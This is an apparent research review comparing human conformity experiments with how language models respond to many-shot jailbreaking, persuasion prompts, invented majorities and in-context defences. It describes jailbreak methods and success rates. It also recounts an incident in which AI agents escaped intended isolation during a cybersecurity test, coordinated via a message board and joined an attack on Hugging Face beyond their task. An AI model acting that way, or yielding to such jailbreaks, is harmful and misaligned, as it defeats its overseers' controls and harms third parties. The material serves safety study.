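A many-shot prompt resembles the litter in the garage because it shows an assistant complying repeatedly without stating what most assistants do. The hotel guests only read a statement on a card about what most guests do. If a statement about most assistants also changes a model's behaviour, the model shows something like social proof, and researchers can compare that effect with the effect of examples.

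A short statement also leaves out two of the suspected causes of many-shot jailbreaking. It contains no series of earlier answers for an attention head to average or continue, and it adds too few words for prompt length to matter, so any effect has to come from its content.

### A remark about what others do

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven classic persuasion techniques make models more willing to help with requests they often refuse. Robert Cialdini, who led the littering experiments, is a co-author. The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs or ingredients. All three models reasoned before they answered.

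For each technique, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt without it, similar in length, tone and setting. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Another language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings matched those of two people fairly well.

Average compliance across the seven techniques rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. With social proof it rose from 57% to 76%.

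In the published example, the social-proof prompt differed from the control only by an added clause about what students commonly do. Both prompts gave the model the role of a student and mentioned that the subject often comes up in university courses. The control therefore already hinted that many people deal with the subject, which may be one reason it had the highest compliance of the seven controls. The 19-point difference is the effect of making that hint more explicit.

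But the extra clause may also have made the request look more like ordinary coursework, so a model could become more helpful because the purpose seemed innocent, not because it was following a majority. Researchers could check this by keeping the university setting but stating that few students do this. If the model is responding to what its supposed peers do, compliance should fall.

The effect looks large compared with the few percentage points by which a message about what others do usually changes people's behaviour, but the researchers deliberately picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A small change to the prompt has the most visible effect on such requests, so the result doesn't show that a similar remark would work on requests the models consistently refuse.

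Meincke and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank the techniques, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. Commitment, in which the model first answered an easier request, produced the largest rise, but another version of social proof might have done better or worse.

In an earlier study, the same team raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models seem more resistant, and they sometimes recognised the attempt to persuade them. One, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it. But the earlier requests were also easier (one was to insult the user), so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference is due to the models.

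### Agreeing with invented participants

When someone asks a language model for dangerous information, its refusal training conflicts with the reported behaviour of others. To test the effect of a majority without that conflict, researchers have adapted Asch's experiment, usually by listing other participants' answers in the prompt.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies that used questions with correct answers. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and colleagues let a model answer first and then showed it what a majority had chosen. Models sometimes switched to the majority's answer whether their first answer was right or wrong, and they did so more readily when they were uncertain. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng and colleagues gave groups of models reasoning problems and reported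 that longer interaction and larger majorities can increase conformity, while having a model reflect on its answer can reduce it.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on a written version of Asch's line task and eight sets of questions about knowledge and reasoning. Seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models gave up their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials, compared with about a third among Asch's participants. One small model conformed in 40.8% of trials, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

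When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, conformity fell by half, to 6.7%. This suggests that reasoning can greatly reduce conformity without eliminating it. Meincke and colleagues suggest that susceptibility to persuasion lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because it persisted in models that reason. But their main study didn't test the same models with reasoning switched off, so it can't show how much the reasoning helped.

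In most of these studies, a model answers many questions once each. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) instead asked the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. Unlike a person, the model doesn't remember its earlier answers, so they could measure how a majority changes the probability of each answer.

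The researchers used ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about how a student who has studied for weeks still feels on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each filled in every blank 100 times. The researchers counted a word as usual for a model if it appeared at least 5 times. They also had another model suggest words that fit the grammar but had never appeared among the answers. Some were close in meaning to the most frequent answer, some partly similar and some very different.

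Each model then answered multiple-choice questions that contained two of these words and two fillers. It did so 100 times alone and 100 times with a list of answers from 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. These participants always picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often alone.

In the sentence about the exam, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when it answered alone. When one participant chose "anxiety", the model chose it 22% of the time. This rose to 66% with two participants and 96% with five, then fell to 68% with ten. When the participants chose "excitement", the model still chose "dread".

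The other sentences and models followed a similar pattern, shown here for ten participants.

| The group's answer | Average increase in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another of the model's usual words | 49 percentage points |
| A new word, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A new word, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A new word, very different in meaning | 0 points |

All six models shifted towards plausible words. When ten participants favoured another of the model's usual words, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose that word 73 points more often, and Claude Opus 5.5, which moved least, chose it 33 points more often. The first few participants had most of the influence. The average shift towards a usual word was already 22 points with one participant, and increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed the average shift by less than 3 points for every type of question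 that showed an effect.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou connect the usual words with informational influence, because the group may help a model choose between answers it already rates as plausible. They consider the new words closer to normative influence. They use these terms to label two settings, "not to claim that a model experiences social pressure".

They are doubtful even as labels. A model that moves from "dread" to "anxiety" may have taken the group's choice as evidence that "anxiety" also fits the sentence, even though it hadn't come up with the word itself. The closest match to the wrong answers in Asch's line experiments is a word that plainly contradicts the sentence, like "excitement". Asch's participants gave the group's obviously wrong answer more than a third of the time, but these models almost never did so.

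We would expect that pattern if the answers of others work as evidence. Evidence that raises one answer from 50% to 95% multiplies its odds by 19, and the same multiplication would raise another answer from 0.005% to only 0.09%. The same majority could therefore determine which of two good answers a model gives but have no visible effect on an absurd one. Ten sentences of a single type are a narrow basis for this conclusion, and choosing the less obvious of two suitable words doesn't involve breaking a rule.

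### Votes that others can see

Deutsch and Gerard separated the two kinds of influence by letting some participants answer anonymously. Bito and colleagues did something similar with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The model played one of 20 people in a meeting voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. In the prompt, the researchers gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. They chose this question because it has no correct answer, so the model should have little reason to treat its colleagues' opinions as evidence. They varied a sentence or two about the situation and counted how often the model voted with those colleagues.

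| Change in the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot was named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The named vote would count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The model would keep working with these colleagues | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues had seen the room | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes make it more important to get on with the others, and the last makes their opinion better informed. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of them. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its colleagues every time the ballot was named, so the prospect of working with them again couldn't increase its conformity.

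These results match the human pattern even on the effect of a secret ballot, where one would least expect it from a machine, since secrecy doesn't change which fruit looks better. The evidence is weaker than 120 runs of each prompt would suggest, though, because for most of the models the researchers used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time. Testing several different decisions, each in several wordings, would have been better than testing one vote about fruit.

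Bito et al. also recorded Llama 3.1 70B's activations just before it voted. They subtracted the activations for the secret ballot from those for the named ballot to get a direction for normative influence. They got a second direction, for informational influence, from the difference between activations when the colleagues had seen the room and when they hadn't.

They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below zero up to about the 25th layer. It rose sharply in the last five layers, presumably because both kinds of influence end in the same vote. The researchers suggest that the model may represent them differently in its early layers, but describe their analysis as unfinished.

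A simpler explanation is that one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about a room. Early layers would probably respond differently to those topics regardless of why the model conforms. To rule this out, researchers could express each kind of influence in many unrelated ways and check whether directions for the same kind resemble one another more than they resemble directions for the other kind. They could then add each direction to the activations, as in the steering experiments, and see whether it changes the vote.

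### Conformity without a wish for approval

A model that conforms more when others can see its vote may be imitating people described in its training text, even if it appears to want their approval. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks describe people who go along with their colleagues, especially when they are about to be evaluated. A model trained to predict such text could learn how a person in a meeting tends to vote, and vote the same way when a prompt puts it in that position.

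Meincke and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, though they admit that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models. In their view, models learn from human text which responses usually follow a social cue. Developers then reward answers that people find polite and cooperative, which may also reward giving in to social pressure.

If training has rewarded a model for pleasing people, it may have a lasting tendency to seek approval, whether or not it feels anything. That tendency should appear across many roles. A model that only predicts what a character would do should conform in roles where people usually do, and resist in roles that call for it.

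*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) describes a partial test. Models played an auditor who estimates a figure in a company's accounts. A colleague then objected, without giving a reason, that the estimate was too high or too low. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and amount of reasoning that Wang tested, an objection from a colleague of equal rank changed the estimate at least some of the time.

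Some objections from the auditor's boss included a hint about promotion, and some from the client included a hint about a job. Someone who wants approval or advancement should give in more after such a hint, as the classic account of human auditors predicts. The models gave in less after a hint than after an irrelevant remark in its place, and they identified the hint as a threat to their independence.

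This fits the idea that a model plays a role the way human writing portrays that role. Auditing standards warn about such inducements, so a good auditor in a text would become suspicious. No such standard applies to a vote about fruit, where Bito and colleagues found that a performance review increased conformity. But the two studies used different models, and the newer ones in Wang's study may simply have been better trained to resist manipulation.

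Wang goes further and argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so any influence on it must be informational. This argument excludes other kinds of influence by definition. But the character in the prompt does have something to lose, and a model can respond to the character's interests even if it has none of its own.

A reported majority can also push a model toward the opposite choice. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, had three models advise a player in a two-player game. In one version, both players receive $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, which the players split if both cooperate. A player does best by doing the opposite of their partner. If the partner cooperates, refusing earns $3 and cooperating earns $2.25. If the partner refuses, cooperating earns $1.50 and refusing earns nothing.

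The prompt stated what share of a wider community believed that cooperating was good. When it didn't explain why this mattered, the models tended to recommend cooperation less often as the share rose. The community's belief was an injunctive norm, a view of what people should do, but the models apparently used it to predict what the partner would do and then recommended exploiting the partner's expected cooperation.

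The trend reversed when the prompt added that the player cared about conforming to the community and being consistent, as well as about money. The models were following the user's instructions, so the reversal isn't evidence that they tend to conform without being told to. The first result is more informative because it shows that a model doesn't automatically copy a majority and can use information about others as the situation seems to require.

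Evidence and strategy don't fully explain why models conform. Soffer and colleagues assigned each model to a "Group Blue" and labelled the other participants blue or green, without explaining what the colours meant. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the wrong majority was blue and fell to 4.2% when it was green. Colour had no bearing on who was right, so a model that treated the answers purely as evidence would have ignored it.

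People also react to arbitrary groups, and in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues they conformed far more to their own group than to another one. The models may have learned this from many descriptions of loyalty and rivalry, including accounts of the experiments, which have been in psychology textbooks for decades. A model that recognises the set-up could reproduce the known result, so unfamiliar situations would be a better test than new versions of Asch's experiment.

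### When the others are real

The researchers invented the majorities in these experiments. In July 2026, however, many of OpenAI's AI agents could see what other agents were really doing. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, then reasoned that its own task was impossible, with "peers doing it. We should continue."

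Following others wasn't the main reason most agents gave, although this behavior looks like social proof. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants who joined at the busiest time, and a participant could have several. Of the 100, 97 were interested in information about how the test was scored, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

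The message board also gave newcomers working techniques, stolen passwords and sometimes direct assignments, so joining became easier and more useful as more agents took part. There was no comparison group with the same tools but no knowledge of the other agents, so it's impossible to tell from this incident how much the other agents' example alone contributed.

Agents don't simply believe what others report, either. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes experiments, prompted partly by this incident, in which groups of agents worked on impossible tasks. The agents typically checked a peer's claim before acting on it. But checking a claim establishes only whether it is true. An agent could confirm that a forbidden shortcut works and still take its peers' use of it as a sign that the shortcut is acceptable.

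## Do numbers and dissent act on models as they act on people?

The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had hundreds of peers on their message board, while most of Asch's students faced about eight people. How much that difference matters depends on how influence grows with numbers. Researchers have measured this in both people and models, and have also tested what happens when one person, or one example in a prompt, goes against the rest.

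### How many people does it take?

In 1951 Asch reported how often students gave wrong answers when they faced different numbers of accomplices. As in his main experiment, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer in 12 rounds.

| Accomplices | Participants | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3% |
| 2 | 15 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 35% |
| 8 | 50 | 32% |
| 16 | 12 | 31% |

Asch concluded in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that three opponents were enough to produce the full effect of group pressure. He thought a unanimous group swayed participants because it seemed to show what anyone would see. Three people who agree already look like a fair sample of humanity, so a fourth adds little.

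The flat part of the table is uncertain because only ten students faced three accomplices and only twelve faced the largest group. Individual scores in such experiments can range from no errors to twelve, so averages of so few people could easily hide a moderate rise. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) also found that Asch's reports are inconsistent. The largest group had 16 members in the 1951 report but "10–15" when a book reprinted it a year later. The 1955 article has results for groups of seven and nine but not eight.

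Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz studied much larger numbers of people on a New York street in 1969. They had between 1 and 15 accomplices stand on the pavement and look up at a sixth-floor window, and filmed the 1,424 pedestrians who walked past. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, larger groups led more pedestrians to join in, but group size hardly mattered beyond about six accomplices.

The effect of group size depends on which behavior is measured. A single accomplice got 42% of passers-by to look up and 4% to stop alongside, while a group of fifteen got 86% to look up and 40% to stop. A glance takes almost no time, so one person was enough to prompt many of them, but stopping takes longer, and the share who stopped grew tenfold with the larger group.

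The street result may also be weaker than its reputation. National Geographic's *What are you looking at?* describes a later study in which Andrew Gallup used a camera to track where pedestrians were looking. They tended to follow one another's gaze, but much less than popular psychology books claim, and the effect didn't increase sharply at any group size.

### Latané's law

The social psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general law for results like these. According to his theory, the impact of other people depends on their strength (their status or ability, for example), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number, and the three multiply. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, applied the theory to conformity. If only the number changes, the law is:

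impact = s × N^t

Here N is the number of people, s is the impact of one person in that situation, and t is an exponent below 1. If t is 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one, and sixteen have four times the impact. Latané borrowed the form from research on how bright a light or how loud a sound seems.

Latané and Wolf fitted the law to three experiments.

| What people judged | Size of the majority | Fitted law | Variation in averages explained |
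|---|---|---|---|
| The length of lines | 1 to 7 | about 14 × √N | 80% |
| The quality of local newspapers | 1 to 12 | 24 × N^0.38 | 88% |
| How likeable a stranger sounded | 1 to 12 | 22 × N^0.49 | 99% |

The newspaper experiment is the most useful for a comparison with models, because the majority existed only on paper. On the Ohio State University campus, Latané and his colleague Davis had 1,008 students sign under "yes" or "no" on four questions about local papers. Some sheets already had up to 12 signatures under one of the answers. A single signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have given the opposite answer, and the average across all the majorities was 36%. That is about as much conformity as Asch found, although the people who had supposedly signed were strangers who weren't present.

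Asch's results fit the law badly. It implies that the first person should have the most impact, but one accomplice had almost none, and the third added more than the first two together. Latané and Wolf suggested that Asch's students trusted their eyes so much that only considerable pressure could make them give in. The first two accomplices may have weakened the students' resistance without changing their answers, much as the first few shots do to a language model. This is a guess, because Asch counted only answers.

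### What 125 experiments show about group size

Bond doubted that a single law could describe how group size affects conformity, because people conform for different reasons in different situations. A participant who fears standing out may feel nearly the full pressure from a small group, while one who treats the others' answers as evidence should be more confident in twenty people than in three.

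A 1989 experiment by Campbell and Fairey, in which participants estimated numbers of dots, gives this some support. When participants had little chance to look at the dots and the group's answer was plausible, the first person had more influence than the next two. When they could see the dots well and the group was far off, the second and third had more influence than the first. Disagreeing about something obvious is more awkward with three people than with one.

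Bond combined 125 experiments that used Asch's lines and a unanimous majority. Group size had a weak effect when participants answered aloud and face to face. Adding ten people to the majority would increase conformity by just over half a standard deviation, and majorities of three to seven had broadly similar effects. Size mattered more when participants sat in separate booths and answered privately. The average effect was then 0.66 standard deviations with a majority of two and 1.24 with a majority of seven.

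We would expect this pattern if the wish to fit in reaches its limit early while evidence continues to accumulate. But only ten experiments with majorities of two or more used private answers in booths. In four others, where participants met the group face to face and then answered privately, larger majorities had less influence. Bond thought those participants may have become suspicious when so many people agreed on something obviously wrong.

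For majorities of two or more, none of the curves that psychologists had proposed fitted reliably better than a straight line. The familiar bend in the curve comes largely from including majorities of zero or one. In Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley's line experiment, one of the three that Latané and Wolf used, the even-sized majorities faced only boys and the odd-sized ones only girls, so some of the ups and downs in conformity may reflect the participants' sex.

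Results also conflict for majorities that people only read about. The effect of signatures kept growing as their number rose to twelve. But when Stang showed 300 students the supposed opinions of absent people, conformity rose as the majority grew from zero to four and then stayed the same at eight and twelve.

Apart from Asch's experiment with his largest group, no experiment in Bond's analysis used a majority of more than nine people. Research on conformity therefore provides almost no evidence about how a majority of one or two hundred would affect someone's judgment of a line.

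### Five participants or two hundred shots

Models seem to respond to numbers in two different ways. When a prompt lists other participants' answers, their influence on the model levels off at about five participants, but many-shot jailbreaking was still becoming more effective at 205 shots. It is not safe to conclude from this either that models respond to numbers as people do or that they don't. The results could mean that models resemble people in the first case and differ from them in the second, or that the two are alike throughout, since each further person or example usually adds less than the one before.

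Diminishing returns are very common. Any share of answers has to flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever makes it rise, and an average becomes less sensitive to each new item. Even two power laws can describe different things. In Latané's, influence grows as a power of the number of people, while in Anthropic's, the model's remaining resistance shrinks as a power of the number of shots.

Latané's law and Anthropic's formula can be hard to tell apart over a short range. Latané's law, as fitted to the newspaper experiment, gives 24% conformity with one signature and 62% with twelve. Anthropic's formula gives the same figures if C = 1.43, α = 0.44 and K = 0.

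| Signatures | Latané's law | Anthropic's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 36% | 41% |
| 6 | 47% | 52% |
| 12 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 138% | 83% |

Within the range the experiment covered, the formulas never differ by much more than 5 percentage points, so either could fit the data from a moderately noisy experiment. Outside that range they diverge widely. Latané's law passes 100% at 43 signatures, which is impossible, so it can't hold for every number of signatures. A study that stops at twelve people can't show whether people follow a law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking.

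The measurements differ too. Psychologists count how many answers follow the group, while Anthropic's power law describes the log-probability of one harmful answer. That log-probability can change long before or long after any change shows up in a count, so the shapes of the two curves are hard to compare directly.

There is also a difference in what the numbers count. A majority gives one answer to one question, again and again, while each shot shows the assistant complying with a new request. Repetition is worth less when the people who agree might share the same mistake. Suppose that several people estimate a quantity and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho). The average of n such estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

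n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.25, three people count as two independent ones, ten count as about three, and no crowd counts as more than four. Someone who reasoned this way would stop caring about the size of a majority while it was still quite small.

People seem to care whether others made up their minds independently. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, citing a 1977 study by Wilder, says larger majorities bring diminishing returns because people see a crowd as one group with one opinion once it reaches a certain size. Bond adds that Wilder's participants paid less attention to people when he described them as a discussion group than when he described them as separate individuals, even though those people had formed their opinions before any discussion.

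A sixth invented participant who also chooses "anxiety" gives a model little new information. The hundredth shot may still be informative, because it shows compliance with a request unlike the previous 99. The same way of learning, applied to different material, could therefore produce both the early plateau and the long rise.

An experiment could test this by describing up to 200 assistants to a model, all complying with the same request in one version and each complying with a different request in the other. If adding assistants kept having an effect only in the second version, the variety of the examples would explain the difference. A comparable study of people would have to show them many separate violations, but the litter experiments used at most sixteen handbills.

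### One person who disagrees

The size of the majority affected Asch's participants much less than whether it was unanimous. When one other person gave the correct answer, conformity fell from 33% to 13% according to Latané and Wolf, and from 32% to 5% according to FORRT's *Conformity*. Asch ran several versions of the experiment, which may be why the figures differ.

Latané's theory handles disagreement by subtracting the impact of the smaller side from that of the larger. In the experiment on likeability, participants read descriptions of strangers, each containing up to 12 favourable and up to 12 unfavourable words from different acquaintances. Their ratings were close to the difference between the two influences, as the theory predicts.

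But a partner in Asch's experiment seems to have done more than subtract his own impact from the majority's. If s is the impact of one person and the exponent is 0.5, seven opponents have an impact of 2.65s, and a single ally would remove one s, or 38% of the total. Actual conformity fell by at least 60%. This is only a rough check, because errors needn't be proportional to impact, but it suggests that breaking the majority's unanimity has an effect of its own.

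Asch had another reason to think so. In some sessions the dissenter was also wrong, sometimes further from the truth than the majority. This dissenter gave the participant no support for the correct answer, yet conformity still fell sharply. Latané and Wolf note that later experiments supported only part of Asch's conclusion.

In a 1971 experiment by Allen and Levine, the partner gave correct answers but wore very thick glasses and plainly could not see well. He still reduced conformity, though less than a partner with normal sight did. So a partner helps partly by providing information and partly by keeping the participant from being alone.

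The order of the answers also matters. Morris and Miller found in 1975 that a partner reduced conformity more by speaking before the majority than after it. An early partner confirms what the participant saw, whereas a participant who hears the majority first may already have begun to doubt his own judgment by the time the partner speaks.

Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which the participant's dissenting partner joined the majority halfway through. Conformity then returned to about a third, the same level as without a dissenter.

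### When others refuse to do harm

Participants in Asch's experiment judged the lengths of lines, which had no moral importance. In a 1965 version of his obedience study, Milgram tested dissent when the choice was a moral one. An experimenter ordered a participant and two accomplices, all acting as teachers, to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The first accomplice refused to continue at 150 volts, and the second refused at 210 volts. The experimenter then told the participant to continue alone.

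Only 4 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. Without the accomplices, 26 of 40 had done so.

Milgram offered several reasons why the accomplices' refusal influenced participants. It showed that refusing was possible and that nothing terrible happened to those who refused. It also confirmed the participant's suspicion that the shocks were wrong. Because the accomplices stayed in the room, anyone who continued did so in front of two people who had refused.

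The accomplices' refusal in Milgram's experiment is the closest human counterpart to a refusal in a many-shot prompt, because both involve keeping a rule against doing harm. But the accomplices' refusal worked against an authority who was giving the participants orders, whereas the harmful examples in a prompt contain no orders.

### Refusals at the start of a prompt

AI researchers have tried adding refusals to prompts as a defence. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) calls this In-Context Defense. The developer collects some harmful requests, records the model's refusals, and places these exchanges before the user's message.

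Anthropic tried this against 205-shot prompts that ended with a request for help with deception. The success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. In Anthropic's main experiment, success on such requests rose from 51% at 128 shots to 73% at 205. From that trend, one would expect deleting 25 to 30 of the harmful examples to lower the success rate by about the same 7 points.

Chen and colleagues found a similarly small effect with ten refusals and 32 harmful examples, so almost a quarter of the examples were refusals. The success rate fell from 63.5% to 55.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5 7B. By comparison, a single partner who dissented from a larger group in Asch's experiments cut conformity by more than half.

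These results suggest that each refusal counts as one example against compliance and that unanimity has no special effect on models. A simple tally would behave the same way, because subtracting ten from 32 still leaves plenty of compliance.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect. Asch's partner disagreed with the majority in every round, whereas the prompts start with refusals and then show only compliance. That is much closer to the case where the partner later joined the majority. On this comparison people and models behave alike, because early dissent has little effect on either once it has given way to agreement or compliance.

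The partner was also another person, whereas the examples in a many-shot prompt all show what *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) calls the "assistant" persona. The model may process a refusal followed by compliance as one assistant changing its mind.

Researchers could get closer to Asch's design by using a list of reported answers. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues and by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, described earlier, the invented participants all gave the same answer. Adding one participant who gives the model's preferred answer would show whether a single ally has a disproportionately large effect. A second version could describe this ally as unreliable, like the man with the thick glasses.

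### Where the refusal stands

As described earlier, the position of a single refusal strongly affected how Llama 3.1 8B responded to many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Crescendo, an attack that gradually escalates a conversation towards a harmful request.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot success rate | Crescendo success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% |
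| At the start | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| At the end | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The last row can't be compared with the two above it, because "at the end" means after the attacker's request. The model reads the harmful examples, then the attacker's request, then a different harmful request that an assistant refuses. The attacker's request is no longer the latest one, so the model isn't answering it directly. It's somewhat as if Asch's experimenter had shown a new card, and someone had answered it correctly, before the participant could speak.

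Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because the model still goes back to an earlier question when that question is harmless. With the refusal added at the end, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and it wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 9.0%. To see how much the refusal contributes, researchers could put a harmless question and answer in the same place. If that also stopped most of the attacks, the content of the added example would matter less than Chen and colleagues believe.

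With a single refusal at the end, the attack's success rate on Llama also never rose above 4.2%, across a range of 32 to 256 harmful examples. If the model were simply counting examples, one refusal should count for less among 256 than among 32. Chen and colleagues attribute the refusal's strength to safety training, which teaches a model to meet many different harmful requests with much the same refusal, so one example of that refusal should push the model's activations strongly back towards it. But a refusal at the start contains the same words and lowered the success rate by only 5.5 points, so the strength of the last refusal must depend on its position.

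Refusals at the start and in the middle are easier to compare with the human experiments, because both come before the request. The later refusal worked better for the model, but the earlier partner worked better for Morris and Miller's participants, so position seems to affect the two in opposite directions.

Latané's theory, in which people have more impact when they are closer in time, would have predicted the result for the model. It doesn't explain the human result, which most likely arose because participants had already looked at the lines when the partner spoke, so an early partner supported a judgment they had just made. When a model reads a refusal at the start of a prompt, the final request is still thousands of tokens away, so there is no judgment yet for the refusal to support.

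The difference in direction may therefore come from the set-up. A fairer test would give the model the question first, then the other participants' answers, with a single dissenting answer either first or last. If the model still responded more to the dissenting answer when it came last, the set-up would be a less likely explanation for the difference from people.

### Warnings

Anthropic's other defence added text before and after the prompt to warn the model against being jailbroken. This reduced the success rate of the 205-shot prompts from 61% to 2% and worked about as well on shorter ones. Anthropic had not yet measured how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use.

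A dissenter shows what somebody did, which is evidence of a descriptive norm. The warning leaves the record of compliance as it is and adds an instruction about what the model ought to do, so it is closer to an injunctive norm. If the warning worked as the swept litter did in the garage, it drew attention back to a rule that the examples had obscured.

The explanation may be less social. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a warning is close to an instruction, so the model may have obeyed it just as it would obey a request to answer in French. In that case, the closest human comparison would be Milgram's experimenter, whose orders carried weight because of who he was, rather than a neighbour's disapproval.

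The position of the added text complicates both explanations. Only the warning and Chen and colleagues' final refusal nearly stopped the attack, and both put text after the harmful request. Earlier refusals had a modest effect at best. So the warning may have worked because of its content or because of its position near the end of the input.

A rule's effect on people depends on its timing as well as its content. Cialdini and colleagues found that a rule affects behaviour mainly when something has just drawn attention to it, so a reminder should work best shortly before the act. For models, researchers could separate the effect of the warning's content from that of its timing by placing it only at the start of a 205-shot prompt, where refusals had little effect. If the attack's success rate still stayed near 2%, the warning's content would have to be the reason. They could also replace the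 warning with a sentence of the same length, in the same place, stating that most assistants refuse such requests. This would directly compare a descriptive norm with an injunctive one.

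## Are the examples more like a person's own past behaviour than the behaviour of others?

A standard many-shot prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and the model, so it presents every compliant answer as the model's own. If the model processes those answers as its own earlier turns, they are comparable to a person's past behaviour, not to the majority in Asch's experiments.

Psychologists have studied several effects that might be closer to many-shot jailbreaking than social proof is. People like to stay consistent with what they have already done, they can be mistaken about what they did, and they tend to repeat things they have just seen or heard, no matter who did or said them.

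### Does it matter whose answers they are?

Anthropic tested three changes to the format of its insult examples. It swapped the labels so that the insulting answers appeared under the user's name, replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer", or translated the conversations into another language. Each change altered the initial probability of an insult, but further examples raised that probability at about the same rate as before. The changes also seemed to make the attack stronger, which Anthropic suggests may be because the unfamiliar formats were less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

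If the effect came from consistency with the model's own past behaviour, insults under somebody else's name should influence it less. So the result seems to show that it doesn't matter who acted.

That conclusion has two problems. The researchers presumably swapped the labels throughout, including in the final exchange, so the speaker who answered in the examples also answered at the end, and the pattern stayed the same. The labels may also have little influence on who the model takes to be speaking.

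Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied that second problem in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text under different speaker labels, so the probes could tell the speakers apart only by the labels. They then applied the probes to a gardening conversation that included the model's private reasoning. The probes gave that reasoning an average score of 85% for being the model's own thoughts. The score was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's, so the style of the text had far more influence than the label.

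Models may also use other shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* found that models trained to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's text often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the beginning of the input.

An answer written in a chatbot's usual style might therefore still register as the assistant's after the labels are swapped. If so, Anthropic's swap hardly changed the apparent speaker and can't show whether the speaker matters. This is only a possibility, because Ye and colleagues didn't run their probes on Anthropic's prompts.

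A better test would keep the compliant answers but vary whether they came from the model itself, one other assistant, or a hundred different ones. The final request would always go to the model under its normal label. If consistency drives the effect, the model's own answers should have the most influence. If the model follows crowds, the hundred assistants' answers should. If it only repeats what it has read, all three versions should work equally well. Because style can override labels, the researchers would have to give the other assistants recognisably different writing styles.

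### One favour leads to another

The best-known study of consistency with past conduct is Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, with a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they phoned again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list its products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In a third group, who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, 33% agreed to the visit, so doing the small favour seems to have mattered more than promising it.

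In a second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. Only 17% of residents agreed when this was the first request. Among those who had already accepted a small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed after signing a petition to keep California beautiful, although the issue, the task and the person asking were all different.

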